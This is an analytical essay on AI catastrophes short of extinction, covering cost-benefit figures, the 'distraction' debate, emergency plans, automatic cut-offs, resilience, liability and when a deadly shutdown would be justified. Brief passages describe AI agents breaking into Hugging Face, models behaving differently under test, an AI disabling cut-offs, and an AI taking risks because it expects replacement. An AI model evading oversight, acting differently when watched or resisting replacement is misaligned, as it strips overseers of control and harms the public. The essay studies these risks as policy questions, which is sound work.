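Governments may not need to decide how much worse extinction is than a disaster people survive. Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes* that the lives of present citizens already justify spending much more on prevention. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, about six times the usual threshold of 10% of the world's population.

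Using estimates by Ord, they put the risk of such a catastrophe from AI, engineered pandemics or nuclear war at 17% over a century, or about 1.85% in the next decade. On those figures, an average American has about a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. However, the AI figure is Ord's estimate of existential risk from AI, which isn't strictly a risk of mass death, because an AI could take permanent control without killing 5 billion people.

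Shulman and Thornley estimate that a set of precautions would cost less than $400 billion over the decade and lower the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. That would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million per life, the bottom of the range used by the US Department of Transportation, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Discounting it by 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion, still well above the cost. About 80% of the benefit, measured in years of life, goes to Americans already alive.

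The weakest number is the assumed 0.1 percentage point reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley defend it as a low bar and do not derive it from evidence about each precaution. On their cautious figures, the programme would pay for itself if it lowered the risk by about 0.06 points. With the reduction they consider more realistic, 0.5 points, and standard values for the other inputs, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs.

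Their argument for preventing smaller pandemics needs less guesswork. They cite an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Lowering the annual chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would therefore be worth $32 billion a year, even if there were no chance of anything worse.

Shulman and Thornley also think Bostrom's kind of reasoning leads to conclusions that are too extreme. If the loss of future generations outweighs everything else, governments should impose extreme sacrifices on living people for tiny reductions in existential risk, such as cutting pensions and medical care to fund sealed underground colonies. Voters wouldn't accept this, so Shulman and Thornley recommend that longtermists campaign for policies that pass an ordinary cost-benefit test.

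They expect such policies to reduce existential risk by almost as much, because the best precautions already pass the test and each one leaves less risk for the next to reduce. In their example, an engineered pathogen has a 10% chance of infecting more than 1,000 people and, if it does, a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. Halving the first probability reduces the total risk by half a percentage point. Halving the second as well reduces it by only another quarter of a point. This is a good reason to expect diminishing returns, but the claim that little risk would remain to be reduced is a judgement about precautions nobody has yet tried.

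The two approaches would still rank some measures differently. Ord puts the chance of full-scale nuclear war this century at about 5% and existential risk from nuclear war at 0.1%, so preventing nuclear war does much better in a count of present lives than in a count of existential risk. Refuges, shelters built so that a small group could survive and restart civilisation, do much worse in a count of present lives because they would save few people alive today. Governments could still pay for refuges if citizens wanted them. An average of $5 a year from each American would raise $1.65 billion annually.

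### Why a strict longtermist might still prevent survivable disasters

A strict longtermist, who decides every question by its effects on the far future, can still have a strong reason to prevent survivable disasters. Such a disaster may be an existential risk factor, meaning that it makes a permanent loss more likely later. Shulman and Thornley make this point about nuclear war and add that a war could change the character of the societies that shape the future.

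Suppose a survivable AI catastrophe raises later existential risk by 2 percentage points, an invented figure. With the experts' 9% chance of such a catastrophe, the added risk is 9% × 2%, or 0.18 percentage points. That is about a seventeenth of the 3% chance of extinction. But if a trillion future lives are at stake, the added risk means an expected loss of 1.8 billion lives, 25 times the 72 million expected deaths from the catastrophe itself.

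The strict longtermist therefore cares about the disaster mainly because of what it might lead to, and the case for preventing it is only as strong as the forecast of its effect on later risk. If the disaster left later risk unchanged, it would lose nearly all of its importance on this view. If it frightened people into making AI safer and lowered later risk by 2 percentage points, then by the same calculation that reduction would outweigh 72 million expected deaths.

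Few longtermists would accept that conclusion. They can point out that nobody knows in advance whether a disaster will make people safer, or that it is wrong to let people die so that others learn a lesson. Most also care about people alive now for their own sake, which gives them a reason to prevent the disaster whatever its effect on the far future.

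## Does concern about extinction draw attention away from lesser disasters?

There is little evidence that warnings about extinction make people care less about the harm AI already does. Researchers have hardly studied whether the warnings draw attention away from future disasters that would kill millions of people but leave survivors. Concern about extinction has probably brought more attention to the causes of some of those disasters, such as AI-assisted pandemics, but much less attention to how people would recover from them.

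### Two complaints that sound alike

People who call talk of extinction a distraction may mean that it draws attention away from present harms, such as discrimination, surveillance and lost jobs, or from future disasters with mass casualties. A government that accepted only the complaint about present harms might move money from research on superintelligence to audits of hiring software, which would do nothing to stop an engineered virus.

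The argument became prominent in May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Leading researchers and the heads of several AI companies signed it.

Lazar, Howard and Narayanan replied the same day in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), mainly making the first complaint. They wrote that AI was already doing concentrated harm, and that governments and companies would use it to undermine people's freedom. But they also argued that a "rogue human" with AI's help could do whatever a rogue AI might do, and probably much sooner. This argument is closer to the second complaint, since such a person could start a pandemic.

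The editors of *Nature* made the first complaint a few weeks later, demanding discussion of "actual risks" in place of "fearmongering narratives" about existential ones (quoted in Price 2024, *Big bang, low bar*).

In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay in the magazine Noema, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues (2023) feared that a focus on extinction by AI would distract people from dangers outside AI, including nuclear war and pandemics. They also worried about workers, privacy and biased decisions, and warned that AI could accidentally kill "potentially even millions" of people, for example if a military built it into a nuclear strike system. They thought flawed AI was more likely to cause such an accident than superintelligent AI.

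Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute raised a different objection in September 2026, telling CNN, in a report carried by Scripps News, that scientific claims have to be falsifiable or they resemble religious arguments. She didn't say there that extinction claims were crowding out other concerns. Herbert Lin, a Stanford researcher who works on nuclear risk, came closer to saying so when he told CNN that very few AI people know or even worry about nuclear weapons.

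The resignation of the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon that month revived the argument. Lennard's *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (2026) named data centres and "AI war machines" among the things people were ignoring. The Nation's *The Real AI Threat Is Already Here* also focused on war. It cited the journalist Yuval Abraham, who reported in 2024 that the Israeli military had used an AI tool called Lavender to draw up lists of people to kill in Gaza, and had bombed many of them at home with their families. The two complaints overlap in war, where AI's harms can be both present and deadly on a large scale.

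### How one fear could crowd out another

Richards and colleagues give the fullest account of how the distraction would work. Governments can pass only so many laws a year, researchers have limited time, and funders have to choose what to support. People also take cues from one another about what deserves attention, so a whole society can end up concentrating on one danger.

Rules written with superintelligence in mind might also work poorly for other problems. For example, limits on releasing AI models openly could help prevent a rogue AI from emerging, but Richards and colleagues think such limits could also make AI companies less transparent and protect monopolies.

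They add that putting extinction first may impair work on known risks, but not the other way round. Limited attention can't explain this difference by itself, since a year of hearings on hiring software also leaves less time for hearings on extinction. So they must also claim that extinction is so extreme a prospect that it distorts any discussion in which it comes up. This claim about psychology and politics is plausible, but it needs evidence.

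Lesser disasters can get a smaller share of attention without getting less attention overall. Suppose a parliament spends 100 hours a year on AI risks, 20 of them on mass-casualty disasters. If warnings about extinction raise the total to 150 hours but cut the share for mass-casualty disasters to 15%, those disasters get 22.5 hours. They would get less time than before only if their share fell below 13.3%.

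Extinction claims could also draw attention away from lesser disasters by damaging the credibility of the people who make them. Officials who decide that these claims are untestable might also ignore warnings about AI-assisted pandemics, especially if the same people make both. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI risk council, dismissed the extinction arguments as "sci-fi" in the Los Angeles Times. If other experts agree with him, advocates who treat a pandemic as merely the first step towards extinction could weaken the case for concern about lesser disasters, which laboratory trials and cybersecurity tests can at least partly check.

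But so far, much of the public seems to believe the extinction warnings. The Nation cites data scientist David Shor's finding that 64% of voters think it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* complains that the warnings get too much credibility because interviewers accept what people in the AI industry tell them and ignore or sideline critics.

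### What the experiments found

*Nature*'s complaint is partly a claim about cause and effect, so researchers can test that part. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the argument into steps. In one version, extinction talk increases hype and investment, which then distract people from present harms. If hype and extinction talk rose together, the release of ChatGPT could have caused both. Even if the talk did cause the hype, someone would still have to show that the hype reduced work on present harms.

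In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether extinction warnings change people's concerns. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants in total, all American except 1,500 British people in the second. They randomly assigned participants to read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. A control group read no headlines. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing style wouldn't affect the results.

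Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter. The table shows how the existential-risk headlines changed the average ratings. A fall in any of the last three rows would support the distraction complaint.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
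| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so they also calculated P values adjusted for the number of tests. After this adjustment, only the two increases in the first row and the 0.18 in the second were statistically significant.

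The only sign of distraction is the fall of 0.42, which narrowly missed significance (adjusted P = 0.051). It did not reappear in the third study, which is a better test because it had more participants and asked each of them to rate every statement. The 95% range for the effect in that study, calculated from the unadjusted P value, is about −0.2 to +0.4 points on the ten-point scale, so a large fall is unlikely. Participants in the third study also rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so, whichever headlines they had read.

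These experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people dismiss present harms, but weaker evidence about the effects of years of news coverage. Participants could also rate every risk highly, while a government with a fixed budget has to choose which to address. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the result is evidence against distraction in individuals but doesn't show how institutional agendas, funding and regulation are affected.

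### Money, laws and searches

Some organisations that work on present harms raised more money after extinction warnings became prominent. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. It also increased its support for the Distributed AI Research Institute from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms.

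President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023, also covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, had warned that talk of extinction diverts resources and lawmakers' attention, but she called the order "quite comprehensive".

Google searches are harder to interpret. A simple statistical model of searches since January 2022 estimates how interest in existential risk from AI affects interest in other topics, allowing for interest in AI generally. It estimates that when interest in existential risk rises by one standard deviation, interest in copyright falls by 0.3 standard deviations and interest in the Algorithmic Justice League rises by 0.3. Most of the other effects are too small to distinguish from zero. The model assumes that no hidden cause affects two of these topics at once, which is unlikely because a single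 news story could increase searches for several of them.

These figures are evidence against a sudden collapse in attention or funding, but they don't show that extinction talk helped. ChatGPT increased interest in every aspect of AI, and organisations that work on present harms might have raised even more if nobody had mentioned extinction.

### Do mass-casualty disasters get too little attention?

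The experiments and funding figures don't measure attention to disasters worse than present harms but short of extinction. Hoes and Gilardi asked about existential and immediate risks, and the grants went to groups concerned mostly with present harms. The closest measure is the search data on lethal autonomous weapons. Search interest in these weapons fell by half a standard deviation after the extinction warnings of spring 2023, but the model shows no clear effect of the warnings, with an estimate of +0.1 and a 95% range from −0.16 to +0.30.

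Counting publications would require better categories. *Worldwide AI ethics*, a review of 200 sets of AI guidelines, sorted them by whether they dealt with short-term problems, long-term problems or both. Its "both" category includes autonomous weapons, interference in democracy and existential risks. Guidelines about a disaster that killed 50 million people would have no category of their own, so the totals wouldn't show how many there were.

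Changes in how much people talk about extinction could provide a better test. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) observed that policymakers had moved away from existential risks by the 2025 Paris AI summit. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) noted in March 2026 that the public had mostly moved on too. Coxon's resignation revived the subject that September. If extinction talk crowds out warnings about AI-assisted pandemics, those warnings should have become more prominent during the lull and less prominent after September. A researcher could check this in newspaper archives and parliamentary records.

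Institutions do recognise AI disasters short of extinction. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee distinguished near-term, catastrophic and existential risks from AI. The committee thought fears for humanity's existence were exaggerated and should not distract policymakers, but it would not rule out a catastrophe. OpenAI's safety rules cover harms that kill thousands of people, and California's law on advanced AI has a much lower threshold.

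Fear of extinction may have helped put lesser disasters on the agenda. At the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk, and only one covered democracy, human rights and fairness. That supports the complaint that concern about extinction draws attention away from present harms. But the organisers had chosen to focus on misuse as well as misalignment, and misuse is one of the most likely causes of a disaster short of extinction.

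A September 2026 Los Angeles Times article about human extinction similarly described a much more ordinary danger, bioweapon attacks that people would plan and carry out themselves. It also reported that Anthropic had blocked a request for help with research that could have made the chikungunya virus more dangerous.

However, most of this attention goes to prevention. Company rules govern which models to release and with what safeguards, but cover little about how to feed people after a disaster. Gruetzemacher found that no state had used research on emergency food to increase its resilience. Extinction talk may have contributed to this gap, because recovery plans are useless if nobody survives. But governments were neglecting emergency food long before AI became a worry, so it is hard to blame extinction talk for most of the gap.

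### How likely does extinction have to be?

Much of the disagreement about distraction is about how likely extinction is. If it were as unlikely as Richards and colleagues think, diverting even a little effort to it would be wasteful. They compare it with an asteroid strike, which could also end humanity, but which people spend little money on preventing because they have more pressing problems. They also compare the case for putting AI extinction first with Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God, however improbable his existence, because the penalty for wrongly disbelieving is infinite.

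*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) makes a similar case, concluding that the existential-risk thesis works mainly as an ideological distraction. It found no sustained self-improvement, strategic awareness or lethal misalignment in AI systems between 2023 and 2025. The period it covers ended before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. That attack was far from lethal, but it makes the lack of earlier incidents less reassuring.

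Price replies to *Nature* that the bigger the potential damage, the more unlikely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. For a technology that could threaten the species, he suggests a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk based on commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident per 10 million flights. By that standard, critics need to be extremely confident before they set extinction aside. He also answers the objection, known as Pascal's mugging, that if tiny probabilities matter, people could block almost anything by claiming it might cause a big enough disaster. He thinks this isn't relevant to AI at present, because the claimed probabilities of disaster are far from tiny.

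Price's principle is a good reason to keep discussing extinction, but it doesn't show that extinction should come first. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament put the chances of extinction from AI and of an AI catastrophe with survivors both far above one in 10 million, so both are worth taking seriously. How to divide money between them depends on factors such as how much more extinction matters and how much each project would lower the risk.

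### Does work on extinction prevent lesser disasters too?

There would be much less to argue about if the same work prevented both extinction and lesser disasters. Richards and colleagues concede that some work does. They expect research on giving AI systems a sense of ethics, and on detecting manipulation, to be useful soon. Brookings wanted most effort to go to more urgent risks, but thought that work on today's misaligned systems might provide clues for controlling much more capable ones.

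Conversely, Brauner and Chan argued in their 2023 TIME article, *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, that dealing with AI's current problems could help prevent extinction. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen offered their work on existential risk factors as a bridge between the two camps because, they argued, present harms can make other existential risks worse.

Work to prevent extinction only partly overlaps with work to prevent lesser disasters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that misaligned AI would cause 20% of survivable AI catastrophes, misuse 60% and accidents 20%. A research programme that halved only the danger from misaligned AI would prevent 10% of them, while one that halved only the danger from misuse would prevent 30%. Someone who funded only the first programme would reduce lesser disasters, but by less than if they had funded the second.

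Safeguards that stop a model from helping to design a virus protect against both large and small outbreaks. But a proof that a superintelligence would obey its operators would do little to stop an operator who wanted to start an epidemic. The argument that work on extinction also reduces lesser risks is therefore more convincing for work on pathogens, cyberattacks and the monitoring of AI systems than for research that matters only once superintelligence exists.

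### Getting the two camps to cooperate

In *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, Sætra and Danaher (2023) propose that both camps borrow from ordinary corporate risk management. They would place every AI risk on one chart by likelihood and impact. Bias would score very high on likelihood and lower on impact, and extinction the reverse. They argue that the effort spent on a risk should then be in proportion to it, and that measures against one risk should fit with measures against the others.

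One analogy for facing both lesser AI disasters and the risk of extinction is a chemical company that faces both spills today and a long-term threat to its whole business. A competent board would prepare for both. It could also acknowledge a risk but decide to tolerate it for now. Critics of extinction talk could likewise acknowledge the danger without agreeing to spend much on it.

Their chart includes disasters between the two extremes. In one example, a society gradually loses control of its water and electricity as it comes to rely on AI to run them. They place this between discrimination in public services, which is already a clear risk, and a runaway AI that poisons the water supply. People who argue only about present harms and extinction could easily miss it.

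But the chart can't settle how likely extinction is, and Sætra and Danaher expect some critics to refuse to use it. The linguist Emily Bender, for example, has said that people worried about existential risk are "not natural allies" of those working on present harms. Other critics think even discussing extinction is a political act that benefits AI companies, so they would object to putting it on the chart.

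Sætra and Danaher suggest a limited truce between these critics and people worried about extinction, an idea they take from Stix and Maas. The two camps could keep their disagreements about extinction and campaign together for measures they both want, such as audits of algorithms and bans on military uses of AI. An audit could check whether a system discriminates and whether it helps people make biological weapons. Limits on military AI could protect civilians now and lower the risk of a war started by a machine's mistake.

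## What would be done differently if these disasters had priority of their own?

Governments and AI companies would spend more on limiting the damage once an AI disaster had begun and on keeping people alive during the recovery. Prevention would change less, because many of the same measures help prevent both survivable and existential disasters. Leaders would also need a plan for deciding when to shut down power or networks to stop an AI, a hard decision because the shutdown itself could kill millions of people.

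### Three layers of defence

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, describe three layers of defence. Prevention stops a catastrophe from happening, response stops it from reaching a global scale, and resilience stops a global catastrophe from causing extinction. Let c, g and e be the probabilities that a danger gets past the first, second and third layers, each assuming that it got past the one before. The probability of extinction is then

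$$p = c \times g \times e$$

and the probability of a global catastrophe with survivors is c × g × (1 − e).

The AI experts' medians from the 2022 tournament, 12% for an AI catastrophe and 3% for extinction, imply an e of 25%. Splitting the 12% into a c of 40% and a g of 30% is an invention, but it shows what each layer does:

| Change | Extinction | Global catastrophe with survivors |
|---|---|---|
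| None | 3% | 9% |
| Better prevention halves c | 1.5% | 4.5% |
| Better response halves g | 1.5% | 4.5% |
| Better resilience halves e | 1.5% | 10.5% |

Someone who cared only about extinction would value the three improvements equally. Someone who also wanted fewer survivable disasters would prefer one of the first two, because the third only turns extinctions into disasters with survivors.

The formula also leaves out how many people die in a disaster that humanity survives. Stored food might reduce the deaths from 2 billion to 500 million without changing c, g or e. Saving those 1.5 billion people would be a huge success for a programme devoted to survivable disasters, though a programme devoted to preventing extinction could ignore it.

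Resilience is least reliable against a hostile AI. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues note that a deliberate attacker can anticipate people's survival plans, so a refuge that protects its occupants from a virus might not protect them from an AI that was looking for them. They recommend spending on the layers of defence whose chance of failure can be halved the most times, and not on a layer that is almost sure to fail. For example, hardly any response could keep the damage from a large asteroid impact from becoming global, so they recommend investing in deflecting asteroids and securing food. By the same reasoning, refuges are a poor investment against a superintelligence that would find every survivor, but they could still be a good one against an AI-assisted pandemic.

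### Emergency plans

An emergency plan for loss of control sets out what counts as an emergency, who must be told, and who can order which measures. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), found no clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response, and no agreement among experts on the best warning signs. Detection depended mostly on AI companies' own tests and monitoring, although models may behave differently in tests than in real use.

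One proposal is for governments and companies to agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it. Companies would also write procedures for escalating an alarm and practise them regularly, while governments would consider compulsory incident reports and protect whistleblowers. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) notes that laws and company policies already refer to loss of control, but that policymakers have no common understanding of what it means.

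Several governments have adopted parts of this. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) reports that China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Chinese guidelines issued that September sort incidents into four severity levels and cover recovery as well as prevention. But China's AI rules still deal mainly with harmful content and ordinary security problems.

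California requires AI companies to report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours for safety incidents. The European Union's voluntary code gives companies two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. These deadlines could help officials respond sooner, but they don't set out what officials should do.

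*AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) explains that the US government's AI Action Plan calls for adding AI to existing emergency procedures. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) called the plan a high-level blueprint that left open questions about who had the authority to do what. Some international bodies could also adapt their existing procedures. Chatham House suggests that the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, could extend its crisis arrangements to financial shocks caused by AI without waiting for a new treaty.

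*AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies were preparing for the political reaction to a catastrophic AI event, which they thought would most likely be a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, or even power and water. Their planning focused mainly on educating members of Congress, which might lead to better laws but wouldn't keep a hospital running during a blackout. OpenAI said its teams also work through a range of scenarios in preparedness exercises.

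Emergency plans could prevent extinction if people catch an escaped AI early. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if the AI gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it, so even a good plan could be useless if officials activate it a week late.

### Automatic cut-offs

Gruetzemacher recommends automatic cut-offs for accidental loss of control of AI, like those already used in power grids and nuclear reactors. He thinks organisations could install them now with little political difficulty, and adds that if a cut-off breaks, it should leave the systems disconnected.

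On 16 October 2026, three US agencies published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test AI agents, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. Under these practices, organisations should automatically shut down the agents involved in an incident, pause similar ones, and resume only after checking that their monitors and shutdown mechanisms work and that the new controls would have caught the original incident. The agencies also advise organisations to expect agents to find and exploit mistakes in their security. The practices closely fit the attack on Hugging Face, but companies don't have to follow them.

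Members of both parties in Congress and some AI companies support a compulsory kill switch for advanced AI, although Curi reports that experts doubt anyone could turn off every AI system. Narrower shutdowns are more practical, provided that operators know what to shut down. Japan's AI Safety Institute warns that organisations may suspend far more than necessary if they can't tell how far an incident has spread.

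A cut-off is much less useful against an AI that knows about it and can stay below its limit or disable it. Gruetzemacher also thinks automatic triggers are generally unsuitable for shutting down power across a country, because a false alarm could be catastrophic. He makes a possible exception for attacks that leave people unable to shut the power down themselves.

### Food, water and power

Utilities can keep manual controls and spare parts, and governments can store food, fuel and medicine. Local production also helps when transport fails. *No Place to Hide?* reviews research on which places could best withstand seven kinds of global disaster, including pandemics and large cyberattacks. No country was resilient to all of them. Australia did well against the widest range but would still need trade. Isolation, food self-sufficiency, good government and decentralisation all help, but they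 can conflict. For example, a remote island may escape a pandemic but then run out of imported parts for its power station.

The United States has had a national plan for major cyberattacks since 2016. A draft update from December 2024 ranks incidents on a six-level scale, and the top level, "black", means an imminent threat to essential infrastructure, government stability or American lives (Matthews, *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack*). The plan coordinates government agencies but doesn't provide food or transformers. Gruetzemacher says it is unclear whether US plans could cope with a nationwide loss of critical infrastructure.

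Finland and Switzerland keep emergency stocks of grain. Both countries began them because of worries about war and blockade, but the stocks would also help in an AI disaster. Gruetzemacher considers food the easiest place to start, because research on emergency food already exists.

Food and generators could keep a collapse from becoming permanent, though they would not stop a superintelligence. They would also make it easier for leaders to order a dangerous shutdown when one was necessary.

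### Defences against engineered pandemics

Companies that make DNA can check orders and customers to make it harder for attackers to buy the parts of a dangerous virus. Laboratories can test wastewater for unfamiliar pathogens, and governments can stockpile masks for the people who run power stations and deliver food. These defences work whether a terrorist or an AI designed the virus.

Many DNA companies already screen orders voluntarily, and some cities test their wastewater. Gruetzemacher reported in May 2026 that efforts to pass laws on biological risks had advanced over the previous year, but he didn't know whether any had enough political support to succeed.

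Biodefence probably overlaps with work to prevent extinction more than any of the other measures do. Many AI takeover scenarios involve an engineered virus, and Gruetzemacher thinks that monitoring the equipment needed to make one could keep a rogue AI from doing so. The same monitoring would make a terrorist attack with such a virus less likely. It would do little against an AI that gained power through money, persuasion or control of weapons.

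### Adapting to AI that is already widespread

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues make the general case for such measures in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024). Limiting what AI can do, or who can use it, becomes harder as more developers learn to build it, so societies also need to reduce the harm that widely available AI capabilities can do. People can try to avoid a harmful use, defend against it, or remedy its effects. If criminals planned a cyberattack on a waterworks, police might deter them, engineers might fix the flaw they meant to exploit, and the water company might have tankers ready to deliver water if the attack succeeded.

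Open-weight models follow closely behind the best models, so if defenders wait until a dangerous ability appears in the best models, they might have less than a year to prepare for its spread.

Adoption is hard to measure because it depends on thousands of separate decisions by hospitals, utilities and other organisations. As one indication, *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) cites a Deloitte survey of companies already using AI. Only one in five said they had a mature way of governing autonomous AI agents.

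Jackson, a RAND researcher, argues that adaptation can also benefit a country's economy. He expects frequent AI accidents, because adding fast and unpredictable systems to complicated infrastructure creates failures that nobody can foresee. Countries that handle the accidents well could then overtake countries with better AI. If one country gains $100 billion a year from AI and loses $60 billion to accidents, while another gains $80 billion and loses $20 billion, the second country's net gain is $20 billion larger each year.

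This gives companies a selfish reason to prepare for ordinary accidents, but a much weaker one to prepare for a disaster that would bankrupt them and all their competitors. Learning from accidents also helps less against an AI that attacks only once. But Bernardi and colleagues include loss of control to AI decision-makers among their examples, and people who could still run essential services themselves would find it easier to take back control.

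### Liability and insurance

Strict liability makes a company pay for harm even if it was careful, which gives it a reason to avoid risks that a court might never recognise as negligent. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues suggest that insurance can also create market incentives to prevent accidents. An insurer can charge a reckless company more or refuse to cover it.

Liability law can't work as usual for the largest disasters, because a company can't pay for damage worth many times its own value, and after extinction there would be no court. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed that when an AI system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been much worse, courts should add punitive damages to cover the larger risk. He would also require AI companies to carry insurance.

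Suppose, with invented numbers, that a weakness in a released model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe, which the company could never pay for. The expected loss is $100 million. Suppose the same weakness has a 1 in 10 chance of causing a lesser incident that leads to a lawsuit. If punitive damages in that lawsuit were $1 billion, the company would expect to pay $100 million on average, so it would bear the catastrophe's full expected loss in advance.

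The scheme depends on survivable incidents being reasonably common. If the chance of a lesser incident were 1 in 10,000, the punitive damages would have to be $1 trillion, which few companies could pay. If AI systems gave no warning before a takeover, there would be no lesser incident to sue over. Liability can therefore help prevent extinction, but mostly from the kinds of AI that also cause smaller disasters.

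Current law covers only part of this. The European Commission dropped a proposed directive on AI liability in 2025, but a separate directive gave EU countries until 9 December 2026 to make companies strictly liable for defective software. In the United States, courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless behaviour, so Weil's proposal would probably need new legislation or a big change in legal doctrine. National Law Review predicts that the voluntary practices of October 2026 will become a benchmark for whether companies acted reasonably, and that the agencies' definition of an AI control incident will appear in insurance questionnaires.

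### Two forms of resilience

One of the two kinds of resilience to AI that Gruetzemacher describes keeps it physically possible for people to regain control, however capable an AI becomes. Experts would list what must remain true for this to be possible, such as that people can switch off every large power station by hand, and engineers would then protect each item. He suggests, for example, that restarting a power station should require at least two people to confirm their identity in person. He also warns against designing these protections only with human attackers in mind, since an AI could find weaknesses that people would miss.

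The other kind limits the harm from containment. If cities have food, medicine and emergency power, a government can shut down networks or the grid with fewer deaths. These supplies also help after ordinary disasters. Gruetzemacher thinks they reduce existential risk as well, because leaders are more likely to order a shutdown in time if they expect it to be survivable.

Gruetzemacher expects both kinds of resilience to deter an AI from attacking, because its plans would be harder to make and the threat of a shutdown would be more believable. He acknowledges that deterrence might fail if an AI expected its developers to replace it soon, since it might then take large risks. In such cases, resilience could cause some takeovers that would have succeeded to fail, so existential risk would fall but survivable disasters would become more common.

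### When would a deadly shutdown be justified?

Gruetzemacher proposes that the threshold for any type of containment should be roughly proportional to the damage the containment would cause. If disconnecting a country's data centres would cost $500 billion, an AI that threatened $5 billion of damage wouldn't justify it.

The rule works badly if "damage" means harm already done. An AI that has killed 200 million people but is running out of computers may be less dangerous than one that has killed 26 and is about to take over the power grid. Past deaths are useful evidence, but a shutdown can prevent only future harm. Whoever decides on a shutdown should therefore compare the harm it would prevent with the harm it would cause.

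To make this precise, let K be the number of people the shutdown would kill, and L the expected number it would save from disasters short of extinction. Let r be the reduction in the probability of extinction, and H the number of lives that extinction would cost. A shutdown does more good than harm if

$$r \times H + L > K$$

Suppose the shutdown would save 20 million people from lesser disasters. The table shows how large r must then be, depending on whether future lives count and whether stored food and medicine reduce the shutdown's death toll from 100 million to 30 million.

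| Lives lost in extinction (H) | Required r if the shutdown kills 100 million | Required r if it kills 30 million |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion alive today | 1 percentage point | 0.13 points |
| Those and 40 billion future people | 0.17 points | 0.02 points |
| Those and a trillion future people | 0.008 points | 0.001 points |

Preparation makes the required reduction in risk one-eighth as large in every row. Preparation also saves 70 million lives if the alarm is false.

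Whether the shutdown is justified depends on how much it reduces the probability of extinction, however high that probability was to begin with. Suppose the AI has a 10% chance of causing extinction, but so many copies would survive a shutdown that the chance would fall only to 9.5%. If the shutdown killed 100 million people, that half-point reduction would be too small to justify it in the first row, but more than enough in the second.

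In the last row, leaders who counted a trillion future people would order a shutdown that killed 100 million people to remove a 1 in 12,500 chance of extinction. Eighty such shutdowns would kill as many people as are alive today, and most likely every alarm would have been false. Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to give future lives less weight or limit how many people a government may kill to avoid a small risk.

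Someone who gives future lives great weight also has their own reason to hesitate, because a shutdown could start a war or lead to a collapse from which people never recover. If that added 0.1 percentage points to existential risk, the increase would be more than twelve times the reduction required in the last row. The shutdown would be justified only if it reduced the risk from AI by more than it increased these other risks.

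Nobody could estimate these probabilities accurately during an attack. Gruetzemacher would require very strong evidence and approval at the highest political level before a widespread shutdown, but recognises that such evidence may not arrive quickly. Officials could at least estimate K beforehand, by studying which hospitals have generators and how long each city's food would last.

### The case against separate priority

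One objection is that survivable and existential disasters often have the same causes, so a separate programme may only add another set of committees. But *Extinction of the human species* argues that a civilisation that deals well with catastrophic threats should have more resources and better coordination when it faces a threat of extinction. Shared causes are a good argument against duplicating prevention work, but a weaker argument against storing food, which prevention programmes don't do.

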